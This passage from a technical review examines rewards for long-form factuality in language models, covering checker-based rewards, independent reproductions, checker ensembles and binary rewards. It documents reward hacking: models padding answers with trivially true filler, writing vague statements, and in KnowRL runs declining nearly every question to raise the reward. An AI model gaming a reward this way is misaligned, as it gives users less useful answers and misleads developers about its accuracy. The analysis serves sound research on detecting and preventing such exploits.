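The model first learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of about 3,000 prompts, then trained online on about 4,000 more prompts. The table shows precision in percent. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the final model's answer to the original model's. FAVA and Factory are two other sets of fact-seeking prompts.

| Prompt set | Original model | After imitation | After online training | Final win rate |
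|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 | 75.1 | 79.4 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 | 62.1 | 70.3 | 51.3 |
| Alpaca-Fact | 60.2 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 50.4 |
| Biographies | 25.9 | 36.5 | 47.1 | 59.8 |
| Factory, hard tier | 22.2 | 26.6 | 54.8 | 47.1 |
| FactBench, Hard tier | 53.3 | 65.1 | 77.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 45.0 | 55.9 | 68.1 | 54.4 |

After training, the average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, and the average number of unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist who had worked there. The trained model's answer included no such list.

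Almost half of the gain in precision, 10.9 of 23.1 points, came from the imitation stage. Offline training with DPO reached nearly the same precision as online training (67.8% against 68.1%), but its win rate was only 37.8%. Online training's advantage was therefore in answer quality, and much of that came from the relevance term, without which online training had a win rate of 43.5%.

### Why filler raises the reward

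Adding one supported claim changes the first term from S/(T + 1) to (S + 1)/(T + 2), which is an increase of

(T + 1 − S) / ((T + 1)(T + 2))

This is positive whenever S is less than T + 1. S can never exceed T, so a filler claim always raises the term. Under plain precision, filler doesn't raise the score of a fully supported answer. With this term, an answer with 5 supported claims out of 5 scores 0.83, and adding 10 filler claims raises the score to 0.94.

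Adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the current S/(T + 1). A model that knows little about a person may have no relevant claims that meet this threshold, but a general truth about the person's profession will meet it easily.

The relevance bonus discourages filler more in accurate answers than in less accurate ones. An answer with 9 of 10 claims supported needs 14 supported filler claims to make up for losing the 0.1 bonus, while one with 10 of 20 supported needs only five.

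Other claim-based rewards have similar weaknesses. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds up the correct claims and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, to stop a model from writing many poor ones. This discourages guesses whose chance of being right is below the penalty, but a filler claim that is certainly true still earns 1 minus the penalty. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies models that answer from retrieved documents, where checkers used as rewards give higher scores to sentences copied from the sources. Its method is also meant to remove trivially true sentences, by checking each one against the question alone.

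Chen and colleagues trained models with different combinations of their three terms. These are averages over the six prompt sets:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
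| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate.

The detail effect is oddly large, given that with a = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. A small but consistent difference in reward can add up over thousands of updates, but the table has one result per setting, so some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

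### Reproducing five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent reproduction of FactGRPO and four other methods. Each method had its own training signal and its own measure of success:

| Method | What training favoured | Main factuality measure in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The answer with higher factual precision in each pair | FActScore |
| FactAlign | Answers whose SAFE F1@100 was above the model's own average, plus supported sentences | SAFE F1@100 |
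| KnowRL | The right format, correct answers and refusals, with partial credit from FActScore | Accuracy on the short questions the model attempted |
| FactGRPO | VeriScore precision, with a relevance bonus | VeriScore precision and number of supported claims |
| FAITH | Short answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Precision on questions the model seems to know |

The first tests repeated each published result in its original setting, and none reproduced in full. FLAME's biographies scored 2.6 points higher on FActScore than those from standard training, compared with a published gain of 5.6. Judges preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%, so the tests did not support the claim that factuality improves without making answers less helpful.

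F1@100 fell by 2.6 points when the researchers retrained FactAlign on a small Gemma model. They had left out the general preference data that the original recipe includes, and the original paper also reports a slight fall without it. FAITH gained 0.33 points, compared with 1.20 for the closest published version. It classed 17% to 56% of questions as unknown but almost never declined to answer.

KnowRL gave the clearest example of a model exploiting its reward. Its scoring favours declining when a model is often wrong, and four training runs ended with the model declining 97% to 100% of the questions. In one of them, the refusal rate rose from 7% in the first fifth of training to 34% in the third fifth and 97% in the last. A fifth run used the same scoring, but its refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. That run combined the paper's learning rate with a preliminary stage of fine-tuning, while the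 others lacked one or both. Although the reward favoured refusing, the learning rate and the starting model determined whether the model learned to refuse nearly every question.

### A shared test

Next, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and gave the resulting models the same tests. VeriScore checked answers to 495 biography prompts and 253 Alpaca-Fact prompts. GPT-4o graded answers to two sets of short questions, SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The long-form columns give F1@K after irrelevant claims are removed, and all figures are percentages.

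| Method | SimpleQA accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Biographies, F1@20 | Alpaca-Fact, F1@19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 41.6 | 32.5 | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 42.4 | 32.4 | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 43.5 | 32.6 | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 40.3 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 17.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

No method clearly beat the untrained model. Only two improvements were statistically significant, both on biographies with the relevance filter applied. One was FAITH's higher precision, which it got by giving answers a few words long. The other was FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain in F1@20, whose significance depends on the choice of K.

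FactGRPO and FAITH lost 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA, but both losses were already present after preliminary fine-tuning, before the models had trained on any reward. Accuracy after that fine-tuning was 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH. FAITH's very short answers also came from its preliminary fine-tuning, which used short reference answers and cut the average biography from 274 words to 3.

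The reward stage changed long-form precision and F1@K by less than three points for every method, and none of these changes was significant. These runs are therefore better evidence that the rewards had little effect than that they made the models worse.

### Off-topic biographies with high rewards

The off-topic answers about garden designers and the Shaolin Temple are two of five examples that Amatya and colleagues published. The last column gives S/(T + 1), the main term of the reward.

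| Person in the prompt | What the answer mostly described | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | Garden designers in general | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of the two names | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen | Japanese art of the same period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

This model's biographies averaged 36% precision, so these answers scored about twice as high as a typical one. Several begin with a statement that the model has no information about the person, which this reward does not penalize.

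The answers come from a run whose reward left out the relevance term by mistake. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the run with the full reward, answers with more filler again tended to score higher.

This shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training taught the model to write more of it. Filler appeared in 36% of the rerun's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that wrote full-length answers. On biographies, the relevance filter removed about 11% of the rerun model's supported claims and 12% of the untrained model's. On Alpaca-Fact it removed 25% and 20%, so training did not consistently increase the share removed. Chen and colleagues' own experiments, which used much longer training, are stronger evidence that a model learns to exploit the reward.

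### Scoring each method's answers with every reward

Amatya and colleagues also applied all five rewards to answers from the untrained model and four of the trained ones. The first row below gives the untrained model's average reward, and the other rows give the difference from that average. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Answers from | FLAME reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | FactGRPO reward | FAITH reward |
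|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.13 | −1.15 | −0.392 | −1.000 | 3.85 |
| FLAME | −0.09* | −0.25* | +0.050* | 0.000 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05* | +0.026 | 0.000 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12* | +0.03 | +0.004 | 0.000 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40* | −2.24* | −0.349* | +1.028* | −3.97 |

Only FactAlign and FactGRPO scored significantly higher than the untrained model under their own rewards (the diagonal), though every model should have if its reward had worked as intended. FLAME scored lower under its own reward, and KnowRL's difference was negligible.

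FactGRPO's large gain comes from the format check. The untrained model's average of exactly −1 means that all its answers failed the check, as did all those of FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL. This column therefore shows which model used the required format and does not measure factuality. Without the check, the main term would be almost the same for FactGRPO and the untrained model, because their precision differed by less than a point on both biographies and Alpaca-Fact.

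The FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH columns show rewards per thousand words, so they depend on answer length. A fixed reward of 1 becomes 4 per thousand words for a 250-word answer and 2 for a 500-word one. Some of FLAME's apparent lead under the FAITH reward may come from shorter answers. The researchers left out FAITH's own answers because figures per thousand words mean little for one-word answers. The other two columns are averages per answer, over short questions for KnowRL and long-form prompts for FactGRPO.

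The FLAME and FactAlign columns also don't appear to contain checker scores. Both methods learn from answers that a checker has already sorted, and their implicit reward measures how much more likely the trained model is to write an answer than the model it started from. That would explain how FactAlign's average can be negative, which is impossible for an F1 score. The table shows that the five training signals favour different answers, but not how much FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore would disagree as rewards.

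### Limits of the reproduction

Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the original run. They updated only a small set of weights added to the model (an adapter), while Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. In five successive blocks of 80 steps, the first run's average reward was 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718. Because the reward barely rose, the run can't show how factuality changes when the reward increases.

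In the original setting, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. The number of supported claims fell, whereas it rose in the original experiment. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one. They describe the result as a test of training with a tenth of the original budget, not of the method, so it does not refute the original result at full scale.

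The shared test has similar limits. It used one 8-billion-parameter model with small adapters and trained each method only once, so it can't show how much results vary between runs. It also put FLAME at a disadvantage. FLAME's central idea is to fine-tune a model on its own answers, so that the model isn't trained to state facts it hasn't already learned, but in this test much of the training text came from a different model, Llama 2 70B.

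### Do gains carry over to other tests?

The original trained model released with FactAlign did improve on LongFact, by about 3 points of F1@100 with either web or Wikipedia evidence. With web evidence, it also made slightly more supported claims, so the gain did not come from saying less. Both tests used SAFE's F1@100, the same measure used to select the model's training answers. They show that the gain holds with both sources of evidence, but not whether it would hold with another checker.

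*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* compares different rewards across several prompt sets. It uses each to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that has already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. One reward is FActScore, and another is FActScore plus credit for the number of claims. The paper's own reward combines a checklist of facts, verified in advance against Wikipedia, with a small model that estimates whether each claim is true. All figures are percentages.

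| Reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate | Factory precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.7 | 76.0 | 40.3 | – | 28.6 |
| FActScore | 57.6 | 78.0 | 40.6 | 29.6 | 35.1 |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9 | 75.7 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 36.1 |
| Checklist and truth estimate | 55.7 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 79.3 | 38.3 |

Training on FActScore also raised precision on the other prompt sets. On LongWiki, one of those sets, precision rose from 53.2% to 64.7%, but recall fell from 50.3% to 47.2%. The judge still considered the answers worse, and their win rate on LongFact was 29.6%.

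The developers' own reward improved every measure in the table, even though it used no search during training. The training prompts included new ones in the style of LongFact, so LongFact is not an entirely independent test. The balance between the reward's parts also mattered. In separate runs from the basic pretrained model, training on the truth estimate alone gave a FActScore of 69.6%, the highest in the study, but cut LongWiki recall from 66.1% to 36.9%. The judge preferred the resulting model's answers on only 15.3% of the Factory prompts.

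*Only Say What You Know*, the closest thing to a second test of FactGRPO, trains five models on the same type of reward and tests them on five prompt sets with a version of VeriScore that runs on GPT-5. The table gives average scores before and after training.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 → 55.5 | 75.0 → 73.4 | 60.6 → 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 → 60.3 | 79.4 → 78.0 | 65.6 → 65.2 |
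| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 64.9 | 79.9 → 81.1 | 67.5 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 → 54.4 | 63.2 → 73.5 | 55.8 → 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 → 63.0 | 67.7 → 80.6 | 61.5 → 68.0 |

Three of the five models improved on F1@K, and the two Llama models improved only through recall. Precision never rose by more than 2.2 points, whereas online training alone had added 12.2 points in Chen and colleagues' study. Since VeriScore's recall also counts filler, some of the additional supported claims may have been irrelevant.

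The contrast is sharpest on the hard tier of Factory, where Chen and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's precision from 22.2% to 54.8%, while in this study it fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. The starting points are 37 points apart for the same base model, partly because this study used a different judge and had probably already fine-tuned the model to reason. This study's training runs were also baselines for a competing method, so the researchers had less reason to tune them carefully. Even so, no one else has yet reproduced the large gain in precision.

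Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used a checker to edit training text rather than to provide a reward. They had Qwen3-4B answer prompts, rewrote its answers without the claims that Wikipedia didn't support, and fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. They then tested it on WildHalu, which covers 500 people, places and other subjects, about half without a Wikipedia page. Evidence from Google Search supported 80.1% of the model's claims, compared with 76.6% after standard fine-tuning.

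The Wikipedia-based filter also helped when claims were checked against web evidence, and the number of supported claims fell by only 3%. On biographies, the share of claims that were supported rose from 36.0% to 42.3%, but their number fell by 28%. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers without checking them, as in FLAME's first stage, did not improve results on either test.

Another of their methods kept only the claims that the model could recall consistently. It raised the FActScore for biographies from 34.1% to 76.4%. However, this version of the metric counts a refusal as fully supported, and the model declined 252 of 500 prompts. In the biographies it did write, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the total number of supported claims fell by half.

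## Choosing one checker, several, or a different reward

Developers who train a model for factuality can use one checker, combine several, or replace the claim-by-claim score with a different training signal. With any of these options, they can also keep another checker out of training and use it only to test the result.

### Relying on one checker

The simplest approach is to pick the checker with the best human validation and use it throughout. In 2025 and 2026 that has usually been VeriScore. Chen and colleagues used it for training and testing, Amatya and colleagues chose it for their shared test, and *Only Say What You Know* uses it to label training data and score the results. Sharing a checker makes papers easier to compare, as long as the language model, search system and K also match.

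Training on one checker can produce gains that also show up under another. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using VeriScore's precision as the reward, then tested it with a checker closer to FActScore. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each one with passages about the subject of the prompt. The share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and WildHalu, fell from 61.9% to 40.6%. Training instead on a language model's rating of overall quality raised the share to 65.4%.

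The main objection to using the same checker for training and testing is that the test can't detect the checker's own flaws. Suppose a model's answers contain 20 relevant claims, 10 of them supported. Training could correct five errors, so that 15 of 20 claims are supported, or leave the errors alone and add 20 supported filler claims, so that 30 of 40 are. VeriScore would rise from 50% to 75% in both cases. A checker that drops filler would give the first model 75% and the second 50%.

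The Qwen model, for example, made fewer unsupported claims, but its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges competing answers to general instructions, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that it tended to write vaguer, more obviously true statements.

### Combining several checkers

If checkers make different mistakes, combining them should make each one harder to exploit. Suppose three checkers judge the same ten claims in each of three answers:

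- Answer D: all three accept the same 8 claims.
- Answer E: two accept all 10 claims, and the third accepts 5.
- Answer F: each accepts 9 claims, but each rejects a different one.

The table shows each answer's combined score, followed by its group-relative advantage.

| Rule | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 0.80 (−0.04) | 0.83 (−0.01) | 0.90 (+0.06) |
| Lowest score | 0.80 (+0.07) | 0.50 (−0.23) | 0.90 (+0.17) |
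| Only claims that all three accept | 0.80 (+0.13) | 0.50 (−0.17) | 0.70 (+0.03) |

Averaging discourages D the most, while requiring agreement on every claim reinforces it the most. Requiring agreement works only if the checkers judge the same list of claims, so FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore could no longer each use their own extraction method.

Taking the lowest of several checkers' scores works poorly when one checker is much stricter than the others. On every tier of FactBench, FActScore gave every model the lowest average of the four checkers, so the minimum of their averages is always FActScore's. Subtracting each checker's mean score for the prompt before combining the scores would prevent a constant difference in strictness from deciding the result.

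#### Why four checkers are not four votes

Checkers that share components also share errors. SAFE extracts claims with almost the same prompt as FActScore, so if that prompt splits one true sentence into four overlapping claims, both scores can rise. SAFE, VeriScore and VERIFY all search Google, so one inaccurate page could cause errors in all three. VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's labels, so using both would largely count the same judgement twice.

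Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to measure how much this matters. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ between them, averaging the judges reduces random error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models that judged whether one text follows from another, a task close to a checker's verdict step. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one if their errors had been independent, and requiring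 unanimity would not have caught those errors.

Agreement between checkers can therefore be misleading. Afrin and Shihab divide each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging shrinks only the specific part, and disagreement between the judges measures only that part. They prove that the judges' scores alone aren't enough to determine the shared error, because raising an answer's true quality and lowering the shared error by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. Determining it also requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

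Picking the best-scoring answer magnifies the remaining error. Suppose the combined error has variance v and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The top score among n answers then exceeds that answer's true quality by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Doubling the number of effective votes halves v, which lowers this limit by 29%, but choosing from 32 answers instead of 4 raises it by 58%.

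Adding one checker that differs in the right way can matter more than adding several similar ones. In the earlier example, answer A had a precision of 0.90. Answer C, which added filler to A, scored 0.95 under a checker that credits filler and 0.45 under one that counts it as unsupported. Averaging one checker of each kind gives A 0.90 and C 0.70. With only one checker that counts filler as unsupported, C would average higher than A only if there were more than nine that credit it.

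#### Tests of combined rewards

Few published experiments have tested combined factuality rewards, and none seems to have trained a model on two or more of FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and VERIFY. The closest is *Helping or Herding?* (2023), in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained a model to write news summaries, using a reward that estimated whether each summary followed from its source. They compared single reward models with groups of five whose members differed only in the random seeds used to train them.

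Combining the models helped only slightly. They all gave high scores to short summaries, so training on the group also produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Combining worked better for general summary quality. One experiment used reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post. A larger evaluator rated the chosen summary above the original model's 90% of the time when the choice used the average score of five separately pretrained reward models, and 85.3% of the time when it used one model's score. Averaging usually did about as well as any other way of combining the scores, and taking the minimum did worse overall.

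Afrin and Shihab found a similarly modest benefit on school mathematics problems, which have exact answers. They used several rules to choose from 32 answers to each of 120 problems. For about 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Using the best single judge's scores selected a correct answer for 7.5% of all problems, compared with 10.0% using the average of five judges' scores and 10.8% using the minimum. No rule was significantly different from the average. Across all possible panels, using five judges selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than using one (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

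Longer training can weaken this protection. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators improved at first, but then its reward kept rising while its true accuracy on mathematics problems fell. The same had happened with a single evaluator.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines different kinds of signal, which looks more promising because a model can't easily satisfy a checklist of facts by saying less or adding filler. But the evidence for this reward comes from its developers, and it doesn't show how combining complete checkers would work.

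Another objection is the number of searches required. At the rates measured in that study, running both FActScore and VeriScore would take about 85 searches per answer, or 43,500 for a training step with 512 answers.

### A binary reward for the whole answer

In October 2025, Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed a reward that doesn't count claims at all. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward works as follows:

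1. Before training, they collect web pages for each prompt and discard prompts with fewer than three pages.
2. During training, the model writes several answers to a prompt.
3. A keyword search selects the eight most relevant passages for each answer from the saved pages.
4. Qwen3-32B reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages together and looks for contradictions.
5. The answer scores 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise.
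6. Training favours the answers that score 1, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Under this rule, one contradiction reduces the whole score to 0, so filler can't compensate for an error, nor can it raise a score that is already 1. Checking the whole answer at once also made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

The table compares the two rewards. The hallucination rates are the percentages of claims that the FActScore-like checker described above judged unsupported. Neither reward used that checker.

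| Model | Reward | Biographies | WildHalu | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| | VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| | Binary | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 81.9 | 50.5 | 41.7 |
| | VeriScore | 61.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |
| | Binary | 46.5 | 28.9 | 43.0 |

On biographies, the 8B model trained with the binary reward made 13.6 claims per answer instead of 30.0. It mostly dropped incorrect claims, since the number of correct ones barely changed (8.6 instead of 8.8).

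The comparison may not be entirely fair. The researchers planned to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, yet the 8B model trained on VeriScore lost 23% on AlpacaEval. Either the drop happened between two checks or the rule didn't apply to that run. The researchers also don't mention a relevance bonus when they describe the VeriScore reward, though Chen and colleagues had found such a bonus important for answer quality.

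Making a score binary isn't enough to keep answer quality from falling. When Chen, Asai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to answers with a VeriScore of at least 0.5 and 0 to the rest, quality still fell. Using the contradiction checker to rate answers from 0 to 10 also failed, because the model learned to write in styles that the checker rated higher.

The main weakness of the binary reward is that an answer can avoid contradiction by saying very little. For example, "I don't know" scores 1. In one experiment, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers when the penalty for moving away from the original model was set to 0.001. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this. The main 8B run used 0.001 without a large drop in quality, so the safe value may depend on the model.

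On PopQA, a set of short questions often about obscure subjects, the trained 8B model declined to answer 55% of the time. Most of these refusals replaced wrong answers, which fell from 71% to 27% of all questions. Correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

This reward also doesn't penalize an invented detail unless a saved page contradicts it. Contradictions were rare in VeriScore's human study, so the reward would miss most of the claims that VeriScore counts as unsupported. But rare contradictions help training. If each of 20 claims has an independent 3% chance of being contradicted, about 54% of answers score 1, and only about 13% of groups of four answers have identical scores, which give the model nothing to learn from.

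### Teaching the model to judge its own reasoning

*Only Say What You Know*, published in May 2026, proposes calibration-aware generation, which replaces the reward with training examples. A reasoning model explores possible facts before it answers, and the method teaches it to mark which of them are reliable:

1. The original model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. VeriScore calculates the share of supported claims in each step of the reasoning.
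3. Steps above a threshold receive the label "reliable", and other steps with checkable claims receive "unreliable".
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer using facts from the reliable steps only, without adding information.
5. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers.

After training, the model labels its own reasoning as it writes, without searching. Smaller models can then go through another training stage, writing their own reasoning and answers and learning to match a larger trained model's word probabilities.

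The threshold expresses how much an error matters. If including a correct step is worth u₁ and including a wrong one costs u₂, a step is worth including when its chance of being correct is at least

u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best in the experiments. A threshold of 0.4 treats an error as doing two thirds as much harm as a correct step does good.

The next table gives average F1@K over five prompt sets, in percent. VeriScore, running on GPT-5, scored every result. The last column shows results without the additional stage for smaller models.

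| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Calibration-aware generation scored highest for every model and raised average precision by 7 to 11 points. Recall fell by 1 to 6 points for the three Qwen models. The additional stage raised F1@K by another 2.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B.

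VeriScore both labelled the training data and judged the results. If it wrongly accepts a type of claim, the model learns to keep such claims and then gets credit for them in the test. GPT-5 rewrote the training answers, checked a sample of the rewrites and also ran VeriScore. The method did better than the others on PopQA and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), neither of which depends on VeriScore. But no one has yet confirmed the long-form gains with a different checker.

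The choice of K may help too. If the median that sets K included answers from the models trained to decline, K would be lower, which favours concise answers. Calibration-aware generation shortened the Qwen models' answers by 56% to 63%.

#### Two studies, opposite results

The two studies disagree sharply about the older rewards. Both trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward and with the binary reward, then measured precision on biographies:

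| Reward | Chen, Asai and colleagues | *Only Say What You Know* |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 23.8 → 48.3 | 30.7 → 29.7 |
| Binary | 23.8 → 54.2 | 30.7 → 29.6 |

Precision rose by 24 to 30 points in one study and fell by a point in the other. The studies used different checkers, but their training also differed, with Chen, Asai and colleagues taking prompts from real chatbot conversations and the later study using questions from Reddit. Each study also favoured its own method, and the later study used the binary reward as a baseline. Scoring both sets of answers with both checkers would show how much of the conflict comes from the checkers.

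### Testing with a held-out checker

A held-out checker can detect gains that come from the training checker's errors, but only if it doesn't make the same errors. After training on VeriScore, for instance, a developer could test the model with a checker that uses the subject's Wikipedia page and gives no credit for filler. VeriFastScore would be a poor choice because it imitates VeriScore.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw this difference when they tested their trained models with PaLM 2 and with an evaluator trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. PaLM 2 had not been trained on those preferences, and its ratings showed more cases in which further training made answers worse.

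The best evidence on held-out judges during training comes from a May 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which used medical and science rubrics, not factuality checkers. A stronger training verifier credited fewer criteria that the held-out judges rejected, but it still credited some.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error were nearly the same. Both often accepted an answer when it met only part of a criterion, when they had to assume something it had not stated, or when it covered a related topic instead of the exact point. A stronger model of the same kind may therefore make the same types of error, only less often.

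An outside test also showed when to stop training. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak verifier's own score did not show this decline. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving on HealthBench until the last checkpoint.

A stronger verifier was not enough, because the rubrics themselves favoured adding content. When judges ignored the rubrics, they still found that training had lowered overall quality, though the stronger verifier reduced the decline from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale for medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 for science. This suggests that a held-out factuality checker should use a different definition of a good claim as well as a different language model.

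A held-out checker is also imperfect. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in a single reference judge cannot be distinguished from errors that all the training judges share. Two references with independent errors would solve this, but these are hard to find. Scores from two held-out judges from different model families correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A sample of human labels is therefore still useful when two checkers disagree about whether training worked.

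A run of 100 steps with 512 answers each requires 51,200 scores, and testing 500 answers at each of five checkpoints with a separate checker adds only 2,500. But if developers use the test results to choose a checkpoint or adjust the reward, that checker becomes part of training, and they need another one for the final test.

### What to report

Amatya and colleagues recommend that papers report relevance-aware scores together with claim counts and refusal rates. Papers also need to state the evidence source and K, along with some details specific to each approach.

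| Approach | Claim counts and refusals | Relevance | Evidence source and K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | Supported and unsupported claims per answer; share of prompts declined | Precision with filler credited and with filler dropped | Source and search date; K and how it was chosen |
| Combined checkers | Separate counts for each checker; one rule for refusals | Which checkers credit filler | Which checkers share a source; K for each F1@K score |
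| Binary reward | Correct claims before and after training; refusals, which earn full reward | A separate test of answer quality | How the saved pages were found; K if the test uses F1@K |
| Calibration-aware generation | Claims removed, split into correct and incorrect; refusals | Share of "reliable" steps that address the prompt | Sources for labels and for testing; K and the models used to set it |
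| Held-out checker | Both checkers' counts for the same answers; the same rule for refusals | How each checker treats filler | Differences between the two sources; K fixed before training |

Publishing the answers themselves would also let other researchers score them again with a different source, relevance rule or K, without repeating the training.
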